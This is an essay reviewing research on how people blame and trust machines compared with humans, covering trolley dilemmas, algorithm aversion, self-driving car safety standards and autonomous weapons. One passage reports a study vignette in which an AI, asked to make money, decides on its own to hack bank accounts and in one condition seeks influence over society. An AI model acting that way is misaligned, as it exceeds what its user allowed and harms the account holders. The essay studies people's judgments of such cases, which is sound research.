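In an accident or a biased hiring process, something has clearly gone wrong. Sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can save several people by killing one, are useful because people disagree about what the agent should do. In the version that Malle and Scheutz used, a train with four miners on board has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. Either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" can switch the train to a side track, but it will then kill one miner working there.

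Malle and other colleagues had reported in 2015 that people blame a human more for switching the train and a robot more for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz added drawings to find out whether the robot's appearance matters. In their first experiment, with 633 participants, the effect appeared when the robot looked mechanical and the wording didn't emphasise the victim. Average blame on a 100-point scale was as follows:

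| Agent | Switches the train, killing one | Does nothing, letting four die |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Mechanical-looking robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |

People blamed the robot and the human by similar amounts for doing nothing, although this result is often described as people blaming robots for failing to act. The large difference was in blame for killing one person to save four, where the robot got half as much as the human. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people find this sacrifice more acceptable from a mechanical robot because they think of it as more rational and less affected by guilt.

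A humanoid robot described in the same words received more blame for acting than for doing nothing, as did the human and a stationary AI without a body.

The effect has not replicated consistently. It did not appear in a second experiment with 941 participants, where people blamed every agent more for acting than for not acting. It appeared again in a third, but less clearly for the illustrated robot (p = 0.08). When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the 2015 experiment with 200 people, they found a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

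People also do not always want robots to save the greatest number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants on a rescue in which the rescuer must act. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result. In these cases, people want robots to consider who deserves help.

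Unlike in the mining dilemma, participants in the euthanasia experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues judged the AI more harshly than the doctor for switching off Andy's life support, but not for keeping him alive. One difference between the cases is that switching off life support saves nobody else. People may accept a machine killing one person to save four, but not a machine deciding that a life is no longer worth continuing.

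### When a person and an AI act together

AI systems now carry out long tasks for people and choose many of the steps themselves, which makes it harder to say whose decision caused a harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read about a user who asks an AI to make money and an AI that does so by hacking into bank accounts. Blame was far from equal between the AI and the user in each of the three conditions, though it was about equal when averaged over them. When the AI chose to hack without any suggestion from the user, it received 74 points of blame and the user 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI received 47 and the user 87.

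In a third condition, the AI also chose its own goal, deciding to gather money so it could gain influence over society. It received no more blame than the AI that chose only the means (73 points).

A further experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. This makes it possible to compare blame for the same contribution:

| Contribution | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
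|---|---|---|
| Orders someone to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Obeys an order to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack the accounts | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more in every role. The gap was largest for obeying an order, perhaps because people assume that an AI cannot refuse, or is less able to than a person. In the path model's terms, the human could have prevented the harm. The comparison is imperfect because the human and AI figures in each row come from separate experiments, and participants in the second experiment were seven years older on average.

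These results also limit Hidalgo's rule that people judge machines by their outcomes. The AI's blame rose from 47 when the user ordered the hacking to 74 when the AI chose it, although the banks' customers lost their money in both cases. People evidently judge a machine by its decisions as well as its outcomes. They may do so more with a system that can make plans than with a car that swerves to avoid a tree.

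When a team causes harm, often nobody can tell who made the decisive choice. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies about a two-member team that makes a harmful mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The stories didn't reveal which member was at fault. Participants held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human, although people usually prefer to blame someone else.

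Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to the AI's lack of autonomy. A bank's AI seems to work within limits set by others, so people assume that the human was the one who could have questioned the result. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which has the weaknesses described earlier, but Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern with shared-control cars. When a human and a machine may both have failed, people tend to blame the human more. In the hacking story, people blamed the AI more than the user because the story plainly described the AI as having chosen to break the law.

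### Different standards

People judge machines more harshly than humans in some cases and less harshly in others, which a uniform bias against machines would not produce. They are harsher on an autonomous car than on a human driver when a hazard appears without warning. They are harsher on a human than on a machine when either discriminates or obeys a criminal order, or when the two share control of a car that crashes. People apply different standards to humans and machines in how much weight they give to intention, what they think each agent could have foreseen, and how free they think it was to do otherwise.

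The evidence is less clear about which beliefs set the standard for machines. Zhang and colleagues' participants seemed to excuse a car for failing at something they thought only humans do well. Franklin and colleagues' participants did not excuse the car, even though they thought it more likely to fail. The two teams used different stories, and Franklin and colleagues had participants rate their expectations after reading about several crashes, which may have lowered their opinion of the car.

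Intention, foresight and freedom ought to affect blame, so much of the difference in how people judge machines and humans may well track moral considerations. But people can be wrong about what a machine can do. Someone who excuses a self-driving car for not anticipating passengers near a bus is mistaken if its software can predict where pedestrians will walk, and someone who blames it for not stopping instantly may be overestimating its brakes.

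Blaming a robot more because of how it was drawn, as readers may have done in the mining experiments, is harder to defend. Readers read the same description of both robots and of the choice each one faced. If a humanoid body does make people blame a robot more for switching the train, they are responding to something that has no bearing on whether the robot should have switched it.

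## The demand that machines be safer than people

People accept fewer mistakes from a machine than from a person, which may explain much of their aversion to letting machines make decisions. They also apply this stricter standard to tasks with no moral content, so it can't depend on a special objection to machines making moral decisions.

### After seeing a machine err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people play a university admissions officer and forecast the percentile that real business-school applicants had reached among their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts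 or the model's on ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90–97% larger in another that involved ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what participants saw, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. People who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it outperform the human. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model in every experiment, while seeing the human's larger errors reliably reduced confidence in the human in only one.

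The model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so anyone who had expected near-perfect forecasts was right to lose some confidence in it. But the human alternative missed by about 27, and participants who had seen both could compare them. In the first experiment, these participants were about equally confident in the two (2.63 out of 5 for the model and 2.66 for themselves). Across the experiments, most people with equal confidence in both chose the human. Pride in their own forecasts can't fully explain this preference, because it also appeared when the human forecaster was a stranger.

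Later work has narrowed the finding. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and describe the earlier evidence as mixed. Their result is compatible with the forecasting experiments, in which the control group, who had seen no errors, also had more confidence in the model than in the human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A slight change can't remove much error, so people are probably reluctant partly because they want some control.

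### How safe a self-driving car has to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China how acceptable they would find various rates of road death. One group judged the rates for human drivers and the other for self-driving cars. By comparing the rates that equal shares of each group would accept, they estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be as widely accepted. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea and found factors of 5.5 for deaths and 4.0 for injuries.

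The Korean respondents were strict about human drivers too. Half of them would accept a yearly risk of about 1 death per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, and about 1 per 450,000 from self-driving ones. South Korea's actual traffic death rate was 8.5 per 100,000. People evidently tolerate far more risk than they call acceptable, so the ratio between the two answers is more informative than either answer.

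In a further experiment, Korean students imagined taking a taxi whose driver, human or machine, was as safe as the average human driver. Their willingness to ride averaged 6.12 out of 10 with the human and 4.64 with the machine. Another group imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe, and their willingness (5.58) was not reliably different from willingness to ride with the human driver. They still felt more fear and dread than those who imagined the human driver. In the experiments with equal safety, lower trust in the car's driving statistically accounted for people's lower acceptance of its risk, so some of them may not have believed that the car was as safe as they had read.

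Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that only 11% of Americans would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Even fewer would ride with a human driver who was 10% safer, so the reluctance at that level was not specific to machines. People were stricter with the machine only at higher levels of safety.

Drivers' opinions of themselves seem to affect how safe they want a self-driving car to be. The median American claimed to be a safer driver than 76% of the population, and people who rated themselves higher demanded a safer car. Someone who really is that safe would be less safe in a car that drives only slightly more safely than the average person. But at least half of the respondents placed themselves in the top quarter, where only a quarter of drivers can be, so many of them are wrong.

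Shariff and colleagues tested whether this overconfidence causes the demand for safer machines by telling half of 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their own rating from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not reliably less from self-driving cars. Overconfidence therefore doesn't seem to make people stricter with machines.

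In the same experiment, participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Someone content with a typical driver would answer 50%. Participants therefore wanted the car to be 29 points above that level, but 18 of those points applied to human drivers too, and only 11 were specific to the machine.

People can also overestimate how accurate human experts are. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a survey in which Germans guessed that experts get 20–30% of their predictions wrong when they forecast loan defaults or reoffending, but required machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. Bonnefon and colleagues think the experts' real error rate is probably higher than the respondents guessed, in which case the demand on machines was even further from human performance than it seemed.

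### How safe driverless taxis are now

These surveys were about imaginary cars, but respondents' demands can now be compared with the record of a real fleet. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the underlying rates.

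| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's data) | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 19 |
| Any injury (Waymo's data) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 5.6 |
| Reportable to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 3.2 |

Waymo's fleet already meets the standard of being four to five times as safe as human drivers on injuries, but not on reportable crashes. The figures for reportable crashes are older and rest on only 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). IIHS found no reduction in crashes in Austin, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, but Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

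Some features of the comparison favour the taxis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that they didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, and that they often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Many crashes by human drivers never reach police records, which makes those drivers look safer than they are, although Waymo adjusts its any-injury comparison for this.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. RAND, an American policy research organisation, put the rate for human drivers in 2013 at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the distance Waymo's taxis have covered, too few for a precise comparison.

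### What could justify a stricter standard

If a self-driving car and a taxi driver are equally likely to injure a passenger, holding the car to a stricter standard requires a reason other than the passenger's safety.

One possible reason to demand more of machines is that a single fault can affect a whole fleet. Statisticians call errors that tend to occur together correlated. Suppose 10,000 cars each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone this year. The expected toll is one death, and even ten deaths would be extraordinary. Suppose instead there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared software fault makes every car kill someone, for a total of 10,000 deaths. The expected toll is still one death, but it is reasonable to find the second risk worse, because a disaster on that scale would overwhelm hospitals and could bring a city's transport to a halt.

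Shared software also makes each mistake more informative. If a driverless car runs a red light, we have reason to worry about every car running the same program, whereas we have little reason to worry about other taxi drivers when one of them does it. A company can also correct its whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. But Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, notes that in some cases a software fix had not solved the problem.

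To test whether people respond to shared faults, researchers could keep the accident rate the same and vary whether the cars share software. If they do, people should be less strict with a fleet of independently designed cars, and stricter with human drivers who all took the same faulty training course. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that people may see machines as more alike than humans, and so take one biased machine as a sign that all are biased. That inference is sensible for two cars with the same software but much weaker for cars from rival companies. Fear of disaster can't explain the forecasting experiments, in which the worst possible result was a lost bonus.

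Machines may also fail in ways that people don't. A car with a good overall record might still drive into something that any attentive person would avoid, and a pedestrian can't easily guard against that. Switching to self-driving cars also redistributes risk. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a sober, careful driver becomes less safe by switching to a car that is only as safe as the average human driver. Waymo's improvement on human drivers also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

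Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that people forgive machines less readily than people, even for ordinary human mistakes. The model's forecasts were too high or too low, just as the participants' own were, yet people lost confidence in the model faster. This strictness therefore doesn't seem to depend on unfamiliar failures, though such failures might increase it.

Uncertainty about a new technology explains the surveys better. A claim that a car is 10% safer is an estimate, and a passenger may want a margin in case it is wrong. That margin should shrink as evidence accumulates. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same accident rate but telling some people that it comes from a million miles of driving and others that it comes from a billion. Bigman and Gray's experiments offer some support, since stating HealthComp's success rate seemed to narrow its gap with the doctor.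 The students' low trust in the equally safe taxi is also consistent with this explanation. But uncertainty doesn't explain the demands of a person who is as strict after hundreds of millions of miles as they were at the start.

Another possible reason is that self-driving cars endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians. But human drivers endanger pedestrians too, so this reason needs a further assumption, perhaps that most people have accepted the risks of human driving by driving themselves. Researchers could test this by asking some people to judge a car as its passengers and others as pedestrians. If imposed risk matters, the gap between the human and machine standards should be wider for the pedestrians. Imposed risk is a poor explanation of Shariff and colleagues' results, because their participants were setting a standard for a ride they could decline. Those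 participants also wouldn't have controlled the wheel with either driver, though a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down.

Finally, a driver facing a sudden hazard has perhaps a second to react, while engineers have years to find a fault and can test their solution. It is fair to expect more of the engineers, and this may help explain why driverless cars sometimes receive extra blame after a crash. Researchers could test this by describing identical crashes and varying whether the engineers knew about the fault or could not have discovered it. If people care about missed chances to prevent harm, they should be much more forgiving when the fault could not have been discovered. Even so, a company's carelessness is a reason to penalise the company, but it doesn't give passengers a reason to choose a more dangerous ride.

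People sometimes accept a greater overall risk to avoid a particular kind of harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff on betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from something that is supposed to protect us. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Unless that harm was far worse than the disease, they chose the more dangerous vaccine. If people judge self-driving cars the same way, part of their stricter standard depends on the source of a harm rather than the amount.

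### The cost of waiting

A stricter standard costs lives if it keeps safer cars off the road. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Suppose self-driving cars could take over half of all driving and would cause 20% fewer deaths per mile, but regulators hold them back for five years. The cost of the delay is:

37,000 × 0.5 × 0.20 × 5 = 18,500 deaths

The regulators might worry that the cars are 20% more dangerous than human drivers, in which case allowing them would cause 3,700 extra deaths a year. If the regulators could detect the problem and withdraw the cars after one year, they would be risking 3,700 lives for a possible gain of 18,500. Allowing the cars would then save lives on average as long as the chance that they are safer is more than one in six (3,700 / 22,200).

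No fleet could take over half of all driving overnight, and a fault shared by all the cars might do its damage before anyone could withdraw them. Both are reasons to start with a small number of cars. RAND describes a US rule that capped sales of vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards at 2,500 a year for each exemption. Such a cap limits the damage if the cars prove dangerous, while still letting evidence accumulate.

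RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves in which delay leads to far more deaths. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000. The difference is 520,000 lives for 20 years of delay, or 26,000 a year, compared with 3,700 a year in the simpler calculation. The simpler calculation leaves out later improvements to the cars, which account for most of the lives saved in Kalra and Groves's first scenario.

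Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and waiting did not save more lives over the long term in any of them. That result depends on their assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads. If developers could make the same progress with simulations and test tracks, waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless cars, though it says that neither he nor those companies influenced the report.

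If Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes also held for deaths, and on every kind of road, the five-year delay in the example would lead to about 76,000 avoidable deaths instead of 18,500. Nobody has shown that either condition holds, but regulators are now deciding about cars that are more than 10% safer.

Kalra herself does not recommend allowing the cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver. She warns that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would, and Liu and colleagues share this concern. The public's standard can therefore be a reason for caution even if it tracks no real moral consideration. But a long wait might not prevent the backlash. Shariff and colleagues suspect that grand promises of safety make a fatal crash feel like a betrayal, and a company that had waited twenty years to launch a nearly perfect car would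 probably make such promises.

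## The objection that machines lack a mind

Some people would object to a machine making moral decisions even if its safety record were flawless, because they think whoever makes such decisions must be able to think about what is at stake and feel its weight. Bigman and Gray had mostly correlational evidence that this belief explains the aversion to HealthComp, but later experiments varied the machine's apparent mind directly.

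### The kind of mind people look for

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, gave 625 people in the UK nine short stories about Alice. Most of the stories, including the one about the falling tree, came from Hidalgo's earlier work. Some participants read that Alice was human. The others read about one of four machines, whose descriptions differed in a few words about whether the machine could plan and act (agency) and whether it could feel (experience). Participants then rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each action was.

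Like Hidalgo, the team fitted equations that predict wrongness from harm and intention. The table shows what these equations predict for two invented cases, an accident (harm 0.8, intention 0.1) and a deliberate injury (harm 0.8, intention 0.9).

| Alice | Accident | Deliberate injury |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.52 | 0.70 |

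People judged machines that could plan much as they judged the human. They were more lenient about accidents caused by these machines than about those caused by machines that couldn't plan, and harsher about deliberate harm. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the average gap between judgments of the machine and the human was 0.03 for machines that could plan and 0.07 for those that couldn't. A machine's capacity to feel made no consistent difference. This doesn't show that feeling has no effect, because some estimates for it were statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in the other.

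Zhang and colleagues asked how wrong an act was, but the capacity to feel may matter more when people judge whether a machine should be making the decision. When Bigman and Gray varied the description of Colonel Jones, his capacity to feel affected how acceptable people found him as a decision-maker nearly as much as his capacity to think did.

The experiment also shows that a few words can change people's impressions of a machine's mind. Zhang and colleagues warn that a company could choose its words to deflect criticism after an accident. The judgments depend on the mind people think a machine has, so they track its real abilities only if the descriptions are accurate.

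People also infer a machine's motives from its intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with nearly 4,000 people in the UK. In one study, participants read about either a man called Tom or a hypothetical system called OmegaAI. Each starts with very low intelligence and becomes superhumanly intelligent after a breakthrough, which in Tom's case is a pill. The instructions defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

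That definition does not require the goals to be good. But participants expected more intelligence to bring more moral competence, meaning a better grasp of moral norms and of which actions would turn out badly. Their competence ratings rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for both Tom and OmegaAI. They also expected stronger moral motivation, such as a concern to avoid harm and to be fair, and this increase was larger for OmegaAI (d = 1.07) than for Tom (d = 0.56).

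It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent system to understand moral norms better, but much riskier to expect it to care about them. According to the orthogonality thesis, a claim from AI safety research, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A clever psychopath, for example, may know exactly what other people consider wrong and be unmoved by it. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI models currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, which a future developer could skip. In their final study, expected moral motivation predicted trust better than expected competence did. People's trust in a more intelligent machine therefore seems to depend most on the expectation that it will care about moral norms, which is the inference with the least support. Participants also expected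 a more intelligent OmegaAI to be more dangerous, however, so they weren't simply complacent.

### Acting for the right reasons

People may look for qualities in a decision-maker that it does not need. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) defend the common aversion to autonomous weapons, which select their own targets. One of their arguments starts with a racist who joins an army because he wants to kill members of the group he hates. His country is fighting a just war, and he obeys all the rules and shoots only legitimate targets. Something still seems wrong with sending him. Sending a sociopath who follows the rules but does not care about the lives he takes is also troubling, especially if a government recruited such people as a policy.

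Purves and colleagues think these cases show that a soldier should kill only for the right reasons. They also think that acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that machines don't have. An autonomous weapon therefore cannot act for the right reasons, even if it picks the same targets an ideal soldier would.

Philosophers disagree about whether machines lack such states. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins say in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that beliefs and desires probably require consciousness. Many philosophers instead define beliefs and desires by their function. On that view, a system that has an internal representation of a risk to a patient, and acts to reduce that risk, may be acting for a reason even if it feels nothing.

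Machines may have no reasons, but we often accept right acts done from bad motives. If the only surgeon available to Jason cares about nothing but his own reputation, the surgeon should still operate, though his motive affects how much credit he deserves. Purves and colleagues note that their argument fits the philosopher Julia Markovits's account, on which an act has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. But an act can be right without having moral worth in this sense, and getting the right operation matters more to Jason than whether his surgeon is admirable.

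Some of the unease about the racist soldier may also come from a suspicion that his hatred will lead him to break the rules when nobody is watching, and a machine has no hatred. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original argument, concede that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, the argument would favour replacing them with machines. People already reason this way in some settings, as when they preferred an AI compliance officer because they thought it had no ulterior motives.

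Landmines pose another problem. A landmine has no motives, but people usually object to it because it kills whoever steps on it. Suppose engineers add sensors that let it spare children. Purves and colleagues accept that the improved mine faces an objection that the ordinary one does not, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that its benefits could outweigh this objection. Their position is consistent, but if sparing some children is enough to outweigh the objection, the objection will seldom be a good reason to reject a machine that makes far fewer mistakes than people do.

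Skerker and colleagues therefore base the argument on the capacity to act for moral reasons rather than on a soldier's actual motives. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to enemies who can bear moral duties, and that bearing moral duties requires understanding the value of human life. A machine has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die, so in their view it cannot understand that value, however perfectly it imitates someone who does. But the racist soldier has the capacity to act for moral reasons, even though he doesn't use it. The revised argument therefore gives no reason to keep him out of the army and can't explain why sending him seemed wrong.

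### Whether rules can capture morality

Purves and colleagues also argue that machines cannot make moral judgments, because nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules. As set out in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about their article, the argument assumes that a weapon's programming would have to replicate human moral judgment.

Suppose HealthComp's programmers write a rule to operate whenever the risk of death is below 10%. Jason's operation has a 5% risk, so it meets the rule. It would still meet the rule if a better surgeon were arriving tomorrow and waiting were safe, or if Jason were old enough to refuse and had done so. The programmers can add both exceptions, but there will be others they haven't thought of, and sometimes two exceptions will conflict. A good doctor notices what matters in a new case without a rule for it. More than one school of ethics recognizes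 the limits of rules. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that no rule of conduct can do without exceptions, and followers of Kant also leave a good deal to judgment.

The argument works well against a program that follows a written list of moral rules, but no such list settles every answer from a modern language model. Developers train the model on a vast number of examples and on people's reactions to its answers, adjusting its internal settings until its responses improve. Children also learn much of their morality from examples and correction, well before they can state a principle.

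Ruling out a trained model because it still runs on a computer, which follows exact instructions, means claiming that no computation could match good moral judgment. That is much harder to defend than the claim that people can't write morality down in a usable form. People can't write down usable rules for recognising a friend's face either, and computers learned to do that from examples.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. It argues that if developers want AI that is both good and able to help with almost any task, the AI will have to make moral judgments of its own. On this view, the difficulty of writing rules is a reason to build machines that can judge.

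A system that learns from examples may agree with people about ordinary cases and still go badly wrong in an unusual one. This is a serious reason for caution about HealthComp. But it concerns how well the system judges, which developers can investigate by testing it on unusual cases, so it doesn't support a permanent objection to machines.

### Consciousness

Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, argues that critics who call autonomous weapons mindless have misidentified what the machines lack, which is phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, such as what it is like to be in pain or to hear a favourite song. A weapon without this could still deliberate at length, treat protecting human life as its highest goal and risk its own destruction to avoid killing anyone. It might take human life into account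 better than a frightened or exhausted soldier would. Haiden thinks many critics would still object to such a weapon, and that they must therefore be objecting to its lack of consciousness. The weapon could put avoiding a person's death above almost everything else, but it could not appreciate, as another conscious being can, that the person has a life of their own to lose.

It is less clear why a machine's lack of a mind should matter to the person it kills. Perhaps someone who has to live with a decision will take more care over it, but then consciousness matters because it leads to better decisions, and an equally careful machine would do just as well. Skerker and colleagues say that a person who can bear duties can suffer over taking a life, though they allow that an experienced soldier may kill without much emotion. In medicine, we don't treat anguish as a qualification, and most parents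 would prefer a surgeon with steady hands to one who is more distressed by the danger to their child.

Haiden offers an analogy in which the missing experience seems to matter in itself. A newspaper sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. She does her job conscientiously, but Haiden thinks the newspaper has still wronged the pianist. Yet the pianist might be delighted if the critic has many readers and her review will help his career. If the newspaper does wrong him by sending her, the wrong has more to do with how it treats him than with what the critic experiences. Haiden concludes that the main arguments fail to show that killing by a non-conscious machine necessarily violates human dignity.

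### A sign of good judgment, or valuable in itself

A mind could matter as evidence that someone will judge well, just as a medical degree is evidence that a surgeon knows anatomy. Patients who already knew a surgeon's results in detail would hardly need to see the degree. Alternatively, a mind could be part of what makes a decision acceptable, as sincerity is part of an apology. A program that feels no regret cannot really apologise, however good its wording.

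Some critics of autonomous weapons say that machines will never comply with the laws of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. These critics treat a mind as a sign of good judgment. Others treat a mind as valuable in itself, saying that a decision to kill requires a combatant who suffers psychologically and risks sacrifice. Heller (2023) challenges both claims in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

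Good performance by machines could answer the claim that they will judge badly because they lack minds. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* argues that a robot soldier need not be morally perfect, only better than the average human soldier, and cites a US Army survey from the Iraq War in which troops admitted to many war crimes. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that humans need to make moral decisions. But machines may not need the same capacities. A person without empathy is usually a poor judge of what will hurt others, whereas a machine might learn to predict this in another way.

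A track record can only replace a mind, however, if it measures the right thing. Skerker and colleagues distinguish mistakes about the facts (taking a camera for a gun), mistakes in carrying out a decision (reacting too slowly) and mistakes in weighing moral considerations. A machine could make so few of the first two kinds that it outperformed soldiers overall despite having worse moral judgment. Similarly, HealthComp's 95% success rate does not show how often the program operated on someone it should have left alone. People disagree about which parole decisions were right, so it is harder to score the decider. Where there is no good score, it makes sense to rely on indirect signs of judgment, including whether the decider has a mind like ours.

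If people want a mind mainly as a sign of good judgment, their aversion should fall as AI systems build up good records. It should fall soonest for tasks with clear results, such as surgery and driving, and return after serious failures. It should disappear once people believe that a machine judges as well as a person. The 72% who chose HealthComp when it had the better success rate fit this prediction. The aversion may fall too soon, because people who are impressed by a system's intelligence may assume that it also means well.

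If a mind is valuable in itself, better performance won't remove the aversion. People might still choose a machine to save lives, but they would see the choice as a sacrifice and prefer a human whenever the two did equally well. The strong preference for Dr. Jones over an equally successful HealthComp fits this prediction, unless those participants doubted the program's figures. The aversion should also be strongest in decisions about life and death, and weak when a machine only checks suppliers against a company's rules. If consciousness is the valuable part, a machine's capacity to feel should matter more to people than its capacity to plan. The two experiments that varied a machine's apparent feelings don't support this prediction, but neither was a strong test.

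A decline in the aversion would not by itself settle which view is correct, because people may also come to believe that more capable machines are conscious or have moral motives. An experiment could separate the two views by telling everyone that a machine feels nothing and varying only what they are told about its record. If the record made no difference to people who believed both pieces of information, they would be objecting to the missing mind itself. If people stopped objecting only because they wrongly believed that a machine was conscious, it would still lack the consciousness they had wanted it to have.

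## The objection that being judged by a machine is disrespectful

A prisoner who learns that a computer has refused him parole may complain that he was just a number to it, without caring whether it has a mind. He could mean that the program left out facts about him that should have changed the decision, a problem that better software could fix. He could also mean that no person considered his case. Better software would not resolve this second complaint, because it would still be true if the program had every relevant fact and made the correct decision.

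### Paying for discretion

In early 2020, researchers at a university economics laboratory tested whether people will pay for a decision-maker with discretion, the freedom to depart from fixed rules in a particular case. They ran two experiments with 90 students each. About two-thirds of the students were workers, who spent eight minutes moving sliders on a screen and earned ten cents for each one they placed exactly in the middle. The computer paired the workers, doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair, and added all the earnings to a shared pot.

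Suppose one worker earned €2.00, which the computer doubled, and the other earned €0.50. The pot is €4.50, and people can reasonably disagree about how to divide it. An equal split gives each worker €2.25. Another rule lets both keep what they earned and splits the lucky €2.00 equally, so they get €3.00 and €1.50. The other students, the deciders, had each picked one of six such rules in advance, and the computer had drawn one of their picks at random.

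The workers didn't know which rule it was, but they could pay ten cents to choose whether a human or a computer would apply it. In the first experiment, the human was free to switch to another rule after seeing the pair's results, while the computer applied the rule automatically. Of the 60 workers, 55% paid for the human, 18% paid for the computer and the rest expressed no preference. In the second experiment, the human would lose a €10 fee for switching rules. Of the 58 workers, 14% paid for the human, 19% paid for the computer and 67% expressed no preference.

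The researchers conclude that people value human discretion and do not object to algorithms as such. Their samples were small, the students came from a technical university, and only a few euros were at stake. The results also fit both of the prisoner's complaints, because a worker who wanted a person to consider their case would gain nothing from a person who was paid to ignore it. A further experiment could offer a program that can change the rule after processing the pair's results. If workers still paid for the human, they would be seeking something other than flexibility.

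The workers who wanted discretion gained little from it. Only 4 of the 20 deciders who could switch freely did so, and all four went back to the rule they had picked before they knew anything about the workers.

### The fear of being treated as a standard case

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) studied the complaint about missing facts in medicine. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, they found that people were less willing to use care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted the AI more. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. These results fit the meta-analysis in which people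 preferred humans for tasks that seemed to require personalisation.

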